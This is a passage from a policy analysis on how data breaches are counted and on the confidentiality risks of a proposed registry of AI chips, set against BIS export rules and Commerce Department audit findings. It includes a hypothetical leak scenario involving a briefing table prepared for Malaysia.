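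The most serious gap is that nobody counts leaks from downstream copies. Verizon might classify a gas company's leak of Aadhaar numbers under utilities and a bank's under finance, so a count of government breaches would miss both.

### Why the counts mislead

Mandatory reporting makes an organization look more careless than one that can keep its mistakes private. Public administration contributed about 11 percent of all the breaches in Verizon's data but, by the arithmetic above, about 43 percent of the errors. Verizon warns that governments often have stricter reporting duties and that few contributors supply its government data, so the gap may not mean that civil servants make more mistakes than other people. In an earlier edition, Verizon's *Public Administration (NAICS 92)*, errors rose to first place in the sector because new contributors were passing on mandatory disclosures.

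A reporting threshold can keep most incidents out of a regulator's figures, as it does for English councils. Local Government Lawyer's *Data breaches recorded by English councils up 53% over five years* describes an analysis of 78 councils by Passpack, a company that makes password software. In the latest year the councils logged 16,902 incidents but referred only 305 to the ICO, about one in 55. A high internal total isn't necessarily a bad sign. Wiltshire Council told SecurityBrief UK that its total reflected a culture of reporting near misses and new software that detects data leaving the organization.

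US figures have similar gaps. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* found that 36 states require organizations to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 publish what they receive.

The ICO also moves certain reported cases to a separate system and leaves them out of its published figures, and these may include some of the larger and more serious ones (ICO, 2024). It gives each incident only one type, even if several things went wrong, as they did with California's dashboard.

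Better British figures may be coming, because the government promised in a January 2026 agreement to publish a yearly statement on how well it protects personal data, according to ICO's *Objective 1*. The statement would be far more useful here if it included counts of failures by cause.

Open databases are a special case because strangers look for them. Verizon reports that misconfigured data stores are most often found by security researchers, while publishing errors are typically found when a search engine indexes the files and people search for their own names. Both methods work only on the public internet. An outside scan would not have found the permission at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that opened intelligence reports to every user of a closed network. Known misconfigurations are therefore probably weighted toward those that outsiders can find, and mistakes inside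 closed systems may be much more common than they appear.

Researchers can report an open database only if they can identify its owner. Verizon says it does not know how often others have copied the same data without reporting the exposure.

Excessive access for contractors is the hardest failure to count. Verizon doesn't count data that was only potentially exposed, so a case like Sweden's would probably not appear among its breaches. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach gets into the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, the case met the criteria and a contributor had access to the case.

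Differences in how often failures are noticed and reported can greatly distort published counts. Suppose misdirected emails, open databases and excessive contractor access each occur 100 times in a year, and people notice and report 90 of the emails, 30 of the databases and 2 of the access cases. The published count would make misdirected emails look 45 times as common as excessive contractor access, although the two were equally common.

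### Counting incidents or counting records

Even a complete count of incidents would not show which failure exposes the most data. These invented figures cover one country for one year:

| Failure | Incidents | Records in each | Total records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected email | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Misused account | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Open database | 1 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

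Email causes the most incidents and open databases the fewest, but the order reverses when failures are ranked by the number of records exposed. A manager who wants to avoid losing the whole registry would therefore start with the database, even though starting with email would reduce complaints more.

The number of records lost is also harder to use as a yearly measure. If a database like this one is left open once every ten years, nine out of ten annual reports will show no records lost that way, although the long-run average would be 500,000 a year, 25 times the figure for misused accounts.

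On the Isle of Man, reported data breaches rose by about a third in 2025–26, from 152 to 200, while the estimated number of people affected rose more than sixfold, from 4,918 to about 31,600. Isle of Man Today's *Sharp rise in personal data breaches on the Isle of Man* attributes the increase to cyber incidents, each of which can affect many people.

Neither ranking measures harm. The thief in Denmark copied about 260 records for every line in the Afghan spreadsheet, but only the spreadsheet leak led a government to move thousands of people to another country.

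### Who noticed first

How long an exposure lasts depends largely on who is in a position to notice it. The table compares eleven of the cases.

| Case | Time exposed | Who noticed first | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear site list, 2009 | 26 days | A researcher outside government | Looked through new official publications |
| Swedish traffic register, 2015 | At least six months | The agency's own security staff | Read the director-general's decision before the access began |
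| Four Indian welfare portals, 2017 | Unknown | Outside researchers | Clicked through public web pages |
| Aadhaar login for sale, 2018 | Unknown | A newspaper reporter | Bought one |
| Shanghai police database, 2021–22 | At least 14 months | Outside researchers | Searched the internet for open databases |
| Afghan applicants' spreadsheet, 2022–23 | 18 months before the ministry knew | An outsider with a copy | Posted ten people's details on Facebook |
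| California gun permits, 2022 | Overnight, with one interruption | A member of the public | Warned the attorney general on Twitter |
| DHS intelligence reports, 2023 | 57 days | A team within the department | Studied how customers used the library |
| Vietnam-linked passenger records, 2026 | Unknown | An outside security group | Found the database online |
| Danish population register, September 2026 | 22 days of access, ten of heavy copying | The register's administrators | Drew up an invoice |
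| Danish population register, November 2026 | Unknown | The register's administrators | Received a warning from automatic monitoring |

Outsiders noticed the problem first in seven of the eleven cases. Monitoring designed to catch misuse detected it first in only one, the second Danish incident. The DHS team and the Danish billing staff each found a problem while doing other work. In Sweden, security staff foresaw the problem, but their warning did not stop the access.

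The table is bound to overrepresent failures that outsiders discovered, because a registry that catches its own mistake within an hour rarely makes the news. The public might never have learned of the DHS case without a records request.

Organizations appear better at detecting ordinary breaches themselves. Guernsey's data protection authority, the ODPA, asks organizations how they discovered each breach. Its *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025* covers 61 breaches, most commonly emails sent to the wrong recipient. Its *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* reports that organizations were increasingly detecting breaches internally in the first quarter of 2026. People can often spot an email they have just misaddressed, but staff may never check a forgotten dashboard or a contractor's account.

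Insider misuse is hard to catch in real time because the person has permission to be in the system. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to the most sensitive data when they resign or lose their job. Verizon's data includes numerous breaches caught this way, though only after the person had taken something.

### Hours to find, months to fix

Researchers can measure how quickly strangers find an open database by setting up a decoy, or *honeypot*, that contains nothing valuable and records every visitor. The Nation Thailand described decoys that attackers found within hours.

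This can rarely be measured in real cases, because nobody knows when the first visitor came. In Shanghai, the first known copying took place about nine months after the earliest date the dashboard is known to have been open. That interval depends on when one researcher happened to find the dashboard, and on that researcher later talking to reporters. Given the honeypot results, others had probably visited much earlier.

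A visit to a decoy doesn't show that the visitor would have copied a real database, since a visitor may leave on seeing nothing of interest. Decoy results also apply only to systems that anyone on the internet can contact, so they don't indicate how soon someone would misuse a contractor's account or open a misdirected file.

Owners are much slower to fix an exposed database than scanners are to find it. Verizon found that third-party organizations took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations in their cloud accounts. If a database stayed open that long and the first stranger found it after ten hours, strangers could have copied it for more than 99 percent of that time. Closing it ten times as fast would reduce that share only to about 98 percent.

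## How a compute registry would be filled, run and shared

No government is known to run a full compute registry. But the proposals for one, and the partial records that US export controls already produce, are specific enough to follow a chip's record through the same six steps as the record of Ilse Marten's van.

### What one record would contain

Proposals since 2023 mostly agree on the basic fields. That year the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners, to stop anyone building up a large stock of untracked chips, as part of a system for checking compliance with limits on AI training. Later proposals added chip identifiers, sites and reports of each sale. Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported AI chip, with its location and current end-user. The amendment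 is evidently a version of the Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November.

Suppose a company called Larkmoor Compute buys chips for a data center in Malaysia. A record with all the proposed fields might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Who would know it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 of one model, with a serial number for each | The chip designer |
| Owner | Larkmoor Compute, whose parent company is in Texas | The seller |
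| Site | Hall 2, 14 Quarry Road, Johor | The data center operator |
| Transfers | Bought from a server maker on February 9, 2027 | The seller and the buyer |
| Customers | A drug company rents 6,000 chips and a university rents 1,500 | The data center operator |
| Last check | An inventory on June 12, 2027 found 8,190 chips, with two away for repair | The auditor |

No one in the right-hand column has all the information, so the registry's managers would have to combine filings from several companies. The combined record would reveal more than any single filing.

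The customer field is the least settled. Huizenga's "end-user" could mean Larkmoor, which runs the chips, or the drug company, which rents them. BIS long had little reason to ask about the drug company, because it concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

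### What existed in December 2026

The November rule made customers matter much more. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out three duties that produce information of the kind a registry would hold:

- Companies need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
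- Companies also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for a US-headquartered company, such as Larkmoor's Texan parent, are exempt if the required reports are made.
- Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

Whoever exports the chips, ships them on from another country or transfers them within one files the reports for the exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). In Larkmoor's case that would probably be the server maker. The third duty is to investigate customers, not to report them, so much of what a data center learns about its customers may stay in its own files unless it applies for a license or BIS asks for the information.

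A separate rule from January 2026 covers certain chip exports to China itself. One of its conditions limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Checking this requires only a total for domestic sales. The rule requires more detail about remote users. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS lists of intended cloud customers located in, or with owners in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran.

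BIS also collects information from further up the supply chain. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) aimed to improve reporting on chip factories' newer customers, who may be more likely to divert chips.

These records are not a registry, because they cover particular transactions rather than every chip and largely omit chips that never leave the United States. Huizenga's proposal would come closer, but it also excludes chips in the United States, where many of the largest AI data centers are.

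The European Union has a different kind of partial record. Under a 2024 regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water use to a European database. The database describes buildings that may contain AI chips but doesn't list the chips.

### Filing and storage

Registering chips when they are made would be much easier than tracking them afterwards. Convergence Analysis estimated that only two or three American vendors would have to comply, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. But it found no US precedent for requiring two foreign organizations to report a sale between them, and it expected allies to object to American surveillance.

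Huizenga's list of possible filers is much longer. It covers anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer of a chip that is going abroad. Even the firm that guards Larkmoor's building might have to supply information. Each filer would also keep its own copy of what it sent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already takes license applications through an online system, the Simple Network Application Process. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the form takes about 30 minutes to complete. Using the same system for a registry would save money and spare companies another login. It would also put registry records beside license applications, so one overly broad access permission could expose both.

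Some older Bureau of Industry and Security reporting rules, still in force in December 2025, required exporters to submit two copies of each report on exports under certain license exceptions and to keep the supporting records. The two-copy requirement may be left over from paper filing, but a registry built on such rules would start with at least three sets of the same data.

The November rule's instructions for public comments also show how BIS handles confidential business information when it expects to publish most of what it receives. Companies must start the name of a confidential file with "BC" and mark its pages. Files whose names start with neither "BC" nor "P" go on a public website, so an employee who forgets the prefix could publish a trade secret.

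In the same instructions, though, BIS sensibly encourages companies to print and scan the public version instead of blacking out text in a digital file, because readers can sometimes recover text hidden that way. A mistake of this kind exposed Northern Ireland's police officers. The instructions apply to comments, not to reports on chips. A registry should use the opposite default and keep every filing confidential unless an official decides otherwise.

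### Who else would handle the data

A registry's technicians might work for BIS, the wider Commerce Department or a contractor. The proposals do not specify which, but they create other outside custodians, because someone has to check that the chips are at their recorded locations.

Huizenga lists several ways to do that. Auditors could count the chips on site. A US-headquartered company could regularly certify that all its chips were accounted for. Or a chip could exchange signals with a trusted server, and the reply time would show the maximum distance between them. The auditors would hold inventories from many data centers. Whoever ran the trusted servers might hold a continuously updated list of chip locations, which could be more current than the government's own record.

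The amendment allows a design that collects much less. Under it, the final regulations may require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. If BIS relied on these warnings alone, it would receive no information about Larkmoor's chips as long as every check succeeded. But the amendment also allows a full record of locations and end-users. Investigators would probably want one, since a warning about two missing chips is more useful if they can see where the other 8,190 are.

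### Why analysts would need to see so much

A Danish insurer needs one customer's address at a time, but an analyst looking for smuggled chips has to compare records from many companies, for example to find the same serial number at two sites or one owner behind several small firms.

The threshold in the November rule, for example, applies when restricted companies get more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the power of data centers networked to work as a unified whole.

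Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 300 H100s at each of three linked sites:

power at one site = 300 × 15,800 = 4.74 million TPP

power at all three = 3 × 4.74 million = 14.22 million TPP

Each site is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. An analyst who could open only one site's record would miss this. The registry's software could add up the sites' totals and show the analyst only the cases above the threshold, so fewer people would need to read everything. But it would need accurate data on which sites are linked and who ultimately owns each customer, the facts companies are most likely to report wrongly or hide, so someone would still need to look through the records for errors.

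### Other agencies and Congress

Several agencies already take part in US chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to announce this about its own rule, and the disclosure suggests that other agencies would help decide how to use a registry.

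A 2024 program for approving foreign data centers involved even more offices. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to review and approve each applicant, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If each received the application by email, there would be four copies before anyone made a decision. They could instead read one copy in a shared system that logs who opened it.

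The program was also to make public part of what a registry would contain. BIS was to list each approved data center by name and location in its published regulations, so the government had decided that those addresses were not secret. The number of chips and the customers who rent them are probably more sensitive than the address, except perhaps at a site that nobody has publicly linked with AI.

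Congress would receive less by default than it did in 2009, when the law required the president to send it the actual list of nuclear sites. Under Huizenga's amendment, Congress would get unclassified reports on the methods of checking chips, with an optional classified annex, and these need not name any data centers. The amendment also applies the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act. That section generally keeps licensing information from the public, but the responsible congressional committees can obtain it on request, and a committee investigating chip smuggling might well do so.

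### Malaysia's request for a list

On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He argued that officials could not enforce the new American rules without knowing who the importers were. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports that Malaysia lacked proper records of chip customers.

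Malaysia is the clearest current example of a possible registry operator outside the United States. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list to enforce* (2026) reports that the importers' names would let Malaysia track shipments in "a public registry". The phrase is the newspaper's, and it is unclear whether it means a registry that anyone could read or one that the state would run. If anyone could read it, a leak of the companies' names would no longer matter, although companies might object to being listed. If only officials could read it, Malaysia would start its registry with a copy of American data.

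Malaysia would have some advantages in running a compute registry. Its officials can visit a data center in Johor far more easily than American inspectors can, and its registry would be small. The government approved 117 data center projects and ordered their operators not to deal with seven companies that the United States had blacklisted over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

Washington could not easily meet the request with a service for looking up one company at a time, because Malaysia doesn't know which companies to look up. Malaysia needs the list, or at least regular notices of new shipments. A leaked notice would expose less than a leaked list, but Malaysia could soon compile the notices into the same list.

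The United States has reasons to agree. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) urged the Commerce Department to share information with Malaysia where appropriate and help it find out who really owns its new data centers. But the two governments' interests differ. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on the day of the request that Malaysia would not accept conditions that kept China from investing there. The United States would presumably want limits on who could see the list, but it would have little power to check whether Malaysian offices followed them.

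### When a record could be deleted

Larkmoor may scrap its chips after several years, but investigators would have reasons to keep the registry's record of them. Smuggling can be discovered long after a sale, and the November rule's license requirement still applies to a chip after export, even if its new holder had no part in the original deal. Companies must generally keep export records for five years, so deleting a record from the registry would not delete the filers' copies.

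The registry need not keep every field for the same length of time. A serial number and a note that the chip was destroyed may be enough to catch someone who later tries to sell it. The registry could delete details of who rented the chip much sooner, unless an investigation was open. This would reduce the risk only if Malaysia and every other recipient deleted those details too.

### BIS as the operator

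BIS is the most likely American operator, because it already runs the license system and receives the reports. The usual objection is that it has too little money. Before the 2024 election, Convergence Analysis called the agency severely underfunded and doubted that it could enforce chip registration without more resources. From 2010 to 2024 its national security work grew greatly while its funding stayed mostly flat, and it could not afford enough inspections abroad. An agency this short of money may put off replacing old software or hire a contractor in a hurry, as Sweden's Transport Agency did. The shortage is a reason to give BIS a separate budget for the registry, but it doesn't show that BIS has handled its data carelessly.

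BIS's record on intrusions is a more direct cause for concern. In October 2006 The Washington Post reported that hackers working through Chinese servers had attacked its computers. The bureau had to replace hundreds of machines and restrict its staff's internet access for more than a month. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was then tightening controls on chip exports to China. They got in through failures at Microsoft, which hosted the accounts, so better security practices at Commerce might not have stopped them.

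Both cases were intrusions rather than negligent exposures, so they do not show that BIS would leave a registry open on the internet. They do show that capable foreign hackers are already interested in the people who run export controls. If BIS did leave a registry open, it could not safely assume that only a friendly researcher had found it.

BIS also has experience that a new agency would lack, having handled companies' confidential license applications for decades under a law that restricts their release. There is no well-known case of it accidentally publishing them in bulk, but as with the breach statistics, this is only weak evidence of safety. Huizenga would require the Commerce Department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it designs later, stronger chip checks. That is useful, but it concerns the checks, and the database would need a similar requirement.

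### Millions of chips, hundreds of companies

The size of a compute registry depends on whether it lists chips or sites. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that the United States would produce computing capacity equal to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The actual number of chips may be higher, because each less powerful chip counts as only a fraction of a B300. A registry with one row per chip could therefore soon have as many entries as Denmark's population register.

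A compute registry would have far fewer sites. One year's production would fill about 690 sites if the average site held 10,000 chips, or about 3,400 if it held 2,000. Malaysia's 117 approved projects suggest that a worldwide total in the thousands is possible, though some may never be built or may hold no AI chips.

The number of users is even less certain. If BIS, the Treasury, the National Security Council, Defense, Energy and State each had 20 people with access, the registry would have 120 users.

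| | Compute registry, rough estimate | Denmark's population register |
|---|---|---|
| Records, one per chip or person | About 7 million from one year's production | About 11 million |
| Sites | About 700 to 3,400 | Not applicable |
| Companies that file or look up data | Two or three chip vendors, plus probably hundreds of sellers, owners and data center operators that file | 1,039 companies that look people up |
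| Government users | About 120 in six US offices, more if allies have access | Many public offices, including hospitals |

These estimates are loose, and a low reporting threshold could add thousands of universities and small firms, but they allow a rough estimate of the size of a stolen file. At 500 characters per chip, a list of 6.89 million chips would take up about 3.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A list of 3,400 sites, at 500 characters per site, would take up about 1.7 megabytes, which is small enough to attach to an email.

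## Which failures a compute registry would most likely share

Each failure in the other registries depended on particular conditions. The copying in Denmark, for example, depended on outside accounts, guessable identifiers and unlimited lookups. A compute registry might meet only some of the conditions for a failure. A list of every large AI data center would fit in an email attachment, but that alone doesn't mean someone would send it to the wrong person. We can roughly predict what would go wrong by listing the conditions for each failure and checking which ones a compute registry would meet.

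Which failures a compute registry would share depends on its design. In the most likely American version, BIS would run the registry, companies would file through an online portal, about six US offices would read the data, and officials would share part of it with at least one foreign government, such as Malaysia's. The likelihoods in the table are for the first ten years of such a registry. "High" means more likely than not, "medium" means between about one in five and one in two, and "low" means less than about one in five. The likelihoods are judgments, because nobody has the data to calculate them.

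| Failure | Conditions a BIS registry would meet | Likelihood | Share of the registry exposed | Chance of early notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file leaves with more records than intended | All: analysts must compare many records and would probably export them, and a 2025 audit found no check on outgoing data | High | Up to all of it | Low, because the sender thinks the file is harmless |
| Staff can open records they don't need | All: offices with different duties share a system that cannot separate them | High | All of it, but only to people with accounts | Low without regular reviews |
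| A contractor's technicians get access without vetting | Most: technicians could read the data and Commerce has skipped vetting before, but nobody has decided who would run the registry | Medium | All of it | Low |
| A downstream copy leaks | Most, if BIS shares the list with allies | Medium | Often one country's or one company's records | Very low, because BIS cannot monitor the copy |
| Handling instructions get lost | Some: foreign offices may not know American labels, but Congress would not automatically get the list | Medium | Whatever the document contains | Good if it appears on a public website, otherwise low |
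| A database is open to the internet | Few: the filing portal must be online, but the main database need not be | Low | Recent filings, or everything if the main database is open | Fair, because strangers search for open databases |
| Someone copies the registry by enumeration through an outside company's account | Almost none: companies would file records but not look up other companies' | Low | All of it, possibly within days | Good if someone monitors the lookups |

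Based on the cases alone, lost handling instructions would rank near the top and over-wide permissions further down. The order here differs slightly, mainly because of two audits of the Commerce Department, which includes BIS.

### What auditors found inside BIS

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how auditors tested BIS between May 2024 and April 2025 by acting as hackers or disloyal employees who were already inside its networks. The auditors invented more than 100,000 records, with details such as Social Security and passport numbers, and sent them out of three BIS networks by email and other routes. BIS had no tool to detect or block this. Its staff discovered the loss four days later, when they analyzed the incident.

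The test was about attackers, but if 100,000 passport and Social Security numbers can leave without anyone noticing, so can a spreadsheet that an analyst attaches by mistake.

The auditors also examined the application that BIS uses to process export licenses. Employees should be able to open only the cases they work on, but one user could read another office's files. BIS managers confirmed that the software cannot restrict access, so a single account is enough to read all the sensitive trade data in it. At the Department of Homeland Security, a developer exposed a library of intelligence reports by choosing the wrong setting, whereas the BIS application has no setting that would limit access. If BIS added a registry to this application, every user could presumably read the whole registry from the first day.

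This fault concerns access by BIS's own users. There is no evidence that companies filing through the portal can see each other's applications, which would be much worse. Giving staff too much access is also less harmful than letting a file leave the agency, because most of the extra readers are officials who might not open records they don't need. But it makes the other failures worse, since an analyst with access to every record can also export them all.

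BIS agreed with all 13 of the auditors' recommendations and was working on them, so a registry that opens in 2028 might start with better controls. But BIS's history gives some reason for doubt. Nextgov's *BIS dinged on cyber posture by Commerce IG* (2015) reported that an earlier audit found BIS had left basic security weaknesses uncorrected for more than five years and lacked a complete inventory of its systems' components.

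### A contractor that nobody vetted

The Commerce Department has already repeated much of Sweden's mistake. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Failures in the Department's Security Program* (2020), employees of a Canadian subcontractor had administrator access to a document system in the Commerce Secretary's office from June 2014 to July 2018. The contract allowed foreign workers only if they had legal visa status and advance approval from security officers. These workers lived outside the United States, and the department never vetted them or checked their visas. They didn't need the access, because Commerce's own administrators could have installed the software updates, but the main contractor insisted on it.

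In December 2016 and January 2017, staff also sent the subcontractor more than 18,000 records from Secretary Penny Pritzker's briefing book for a searchable archive. They used a secure method of transfer and had four of the subcontractor's employees sign confidentiality agreements. Sweden's Transport Agency had used such agreements in place of vetting. When Commerce later decided to cut off the subcontractor, it failed to remove all of its access, and someone at the company entered the system and changed it after the contract had ended.

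The system contained files on trade talks and reviews of foreign investment while the United States was negotiating with Canada. The auditors thought the access could have been particularly damaging, but this isn't evidence that anyone misused the files. FedScoop reports that Commerce told the Department of Homeland Security about the case but did not consider separate federal rules on harm to foreign relations and the economy. Staff could easily make the same mistake after a leak of chip records, because many breach procedures deal mainly with personal data.

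A registry would still be less likely to suffer from unvetted contractors than from careless exports. The case did not involve the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) own systems, Commerce generally accepted the auditors' findings, and BIS might run the registry with its own staff. A short deadline would raise the risk. Under BIS's November rule, data centers that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, until about February 17, 2027. If Congress set a similar deadline for a registry, BIS might have to hire a contractor before deciding which data the contractor's staff should be able to read.

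### Copies abroad and unfamiliar labels

Downstream copies and lost handling instructions both become more likely as BIS shares the list more widely. In the most international proposals, sharing is the purpose of the registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that inspectors from an international body or national regulators should compare registry entries with chip factories' output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase records from large cloud companies. Inspectors would need both the registry's data and these documents, so an inspector's lost laptop could reveal more than the registry contains.

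A shared system could keep the number of American copies low, but Malaysia wants a list of its own.

Labels could also confuse foreign officials, who may not know what "BUSINESS CONFIDENTIAL" or "Controlled Unclassified Information" requires. A repeat of the 2009 nuclear site mistake is less likely in Washington, because Congress would not automatically receive the list. If BIS also told foreign governments in plain words not to publish or forward it, this failure's rating would fall from medium to low.

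### Open databases and outside accounts

An open database would be the worst of these failures, because a stranger could copy everything without deceiving anyone. It is less likely at BIS than in Shanghai, since only the filing portal has to be online. But the audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found some of the carelessness that leads to such cases. Auditors guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 BIS accounts, and 814 of those still had the standard password that the help desk gave to new users. Employees normally log in with a smart card or a device that generates codes, but nobody had disabled the old passwords.

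When BIS's security team locked the auditors out, the auditors phoned the help desk, which gave them an administrator's password without checking who they were.

The auditors did all this from inside the networks, so a stranger on the internet might not have been able to do the same. But their findings suggest that a new server at BIS might go online with its default password.

Enumeration is the least likely failure, because the current proposals don't let outside companies look each other up. That could change if BIS offered a search service, which would make it much easier for companies to investigate their customers, as the November rule requires. *OHGOOD* proposes that buyers confirm every transfer and that cloud companies record rentals on the renter's account, so its registry could have thousands of outside accounts.

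BIS could let sellers check whether a buyer is registered without letting them search the registry. A buyer such as Larkmoor Compute could get a one-time code from the registry and give it to the seller, who would use it to confirm that Larkmoor is registered. Someone who stole the seller's account would learn nothing about other buyers. This would protect a small registry much better than a daily cap on searches.

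### What changes when the registry is small

An ordinary working file may contain every record in a registry of a few thousand sites, whereas most mistakes in a population register expose a small fraction of the records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a relatively small number of multinational companies to hold the vast majority of AI chips, so even a leak from one company could be serious. Its copy of its own filings might cover a tenth of the world's supply, while no pension office in India holds a tenth of all Aadhaar numbers.

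Publishing totals instead of records is also less safe than it would have been in Northern Ireland. Suppose Larkmoor runs the only AI data center in the Malaysian state of Perlis. A table of chips by state would then reveal how many chips Larkmoor has there. If there were two operators, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn the other's. The registry would have to withhold totals based on fewer than, say, five companies, which could leave much of the table blank.

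On the other hand, a small registry has few users to watch. If 120 users each exported two files a week, one employee could inspect all 240 files in 20 hours, at five minutes each. No one could inspect the 14 million lookups in the Danish case one by one. But automatic alarms might work less well in a small registry, because analysts who look for smuggling have good reasons to open records from many companies, so a thief who did the same would not stand out.

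The hardest problem is that people outside the registry would probably not notice a leak. When personal data leaks, people sometimes find their names in a file indexed by a search engine, or get calls from strangers who know too much about them. A company is less likely to get such a sign, because a rival or smuggler who obtained the file would have no reason to publish it. A rival that learned which drug company rents Larkmoor's chips might offer that customer a lower price, and Larkmoor would only know that it had lost a customer. A smuggler who learned the date of the last inventory could remove chips soon after it and have months before the next one.

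One remedy is to plant a few invented data centers in the registry, each with a working email address. A message to one of these addresses would mean that someone outside had the data. If every recipient's copy contained different invented sites, BIS could also tell whose copy had leaked. Investigators would need to know which sites were invented so that they didn't try to inspect them.

### A briefing table for Kuala Lumpur

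Suppose the registry lists 3,000 sites in 2029. A US official is about to fly to Malaysia and asks BIS how many advanced chips are in each of the country's 13 states and three federal territories. BIS needs to give the official only 16 numbers.

1. **The download.** An analyst who covers Southeast Asia exports all 3,000 sites, with their customers, because that is quicker than setting a filter. A standard report of totals would have prevented the whole incident. An account limited to the analyst's region would have reduced the loss to perhaps 100 sites.
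2. **The table.** The analyst builds a pivot table, a common spreadsheet tool for adding up records by category, and deletes the sheet of records behind it. But a pivot table can keep its own copy. Anyone who double-clicks a total gets a list of the sites that make it up, and the filter for Malaysia hides the other countries without removing them. Converting the table to plain text would have stopped the leak here.
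3. **The approval.** A colleague checks the 16 numbers and approves the file. This check fails, as similar ones did in Northern Ireland and California. It could have worked if the colleague had received a list of everything in the file, including stored data.
4. **The email.** The analyst sends the file to the official, who forwards it to Malaysia's trade ministry. Software that examined outgoing files could have found 3,000 addresses and blocked the message. A digital label that let only the official open the file would have made the forwarded copy useless.
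5. **The second hand-over.** The email has the label "Controlled Unclassified Information". The ministry's staff don't know the term and see a harmless table, so they pass it to a consultant who is designing Malaysia's own registry. A sentence such as "Do not forward this, and call BIS with any questions" might have stopped them.
6. **The test server.** The consultant discovers the stored records and uses them as realistic test data on a server without a password. Someone copies them. A scan of the consultant's servers might have revealed the mistake in time, but neither government knows the server exists.
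7. **The discovery.** Seven months later, a broker offers Larkmoor's customer list to a rival, which tells Larkmoor. BIS searches its export logs and finds the analyst's download. With invented sites in the file, it might have learned of the leak months earlier.

Security clearances, strong passwords and caps on outside accounts would have made no difference, because everyone up to the fifth step was using authorized access.

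The incident combines five of the seven failures in the table, although a regulator that recorded one cause per breach would probably classify it as an email failure. It also shows why the early controls matter most. BIS can directly influence the first four steps, but after that, protecting the file depends on people who don't work for the US government and don't know what it contains.

### Would classification solve the problem?

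A government could put the registry on a classified network that is not connected to the internet and that only people with clearances can use. This would largely prevent open databases, enumeration and misdirected emails. It would probably also lower the risk of careless exports from high to medium, since staff could not attach the data to an ordinary message.

But companies would still have to file on ordinary computers, and each would keep a copy of its filing. Foreign officials could rarely use the secure network, so someone would have to move records to a less protected system for them. An international chip registry might also have to be unclassified, as the 2009 nuclear declaration was. If the secure system was slow or awkward, analysts might keep unofficial spreadsheets.

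People make mistakes around classified systems too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that three BIS employees had stored login details for a classified system in plain text on an unclassified network. Those accounts were inactive or had expired passwords, and the department rated the risk as low.

A mixed design seems best, in which BIS would keep the combined list on a restricted network, have analysts compare records there, and release only specific answers. Officials told GAO that combining records for the nuclear list made them more sensitive. For the same reason, BIS's combined list should have stricter protection than the filings it comes from.

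### How much of it would be news?

A leak does little harm if everyone already knows the contents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, estimates how hard data centers of different sizes are to find. Sites with computing power equal to more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find sites of around 1,000, and sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

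If this is right, a major power would learn little from a leaked registry about where the largest sites are, but more about small sites, customers and the movement of individual chips. Criminals don't have satellites, so they would learn more from the leak than an intelligence service would.

*OHGOOD* takes this argument furthest and recommends making the whole register public by default. It notes that the IAEA already publishes the locations of member states' nuclear reactors. A public register cannot leak, and researchers could check it for errors. But *OHGOOD* also warns that thieves could combine the data with public records of ships, planes and trains to work out when chips are in transit. It suggests publishing such data late or leaving it out, and sharing exact locations only with trusted partners.

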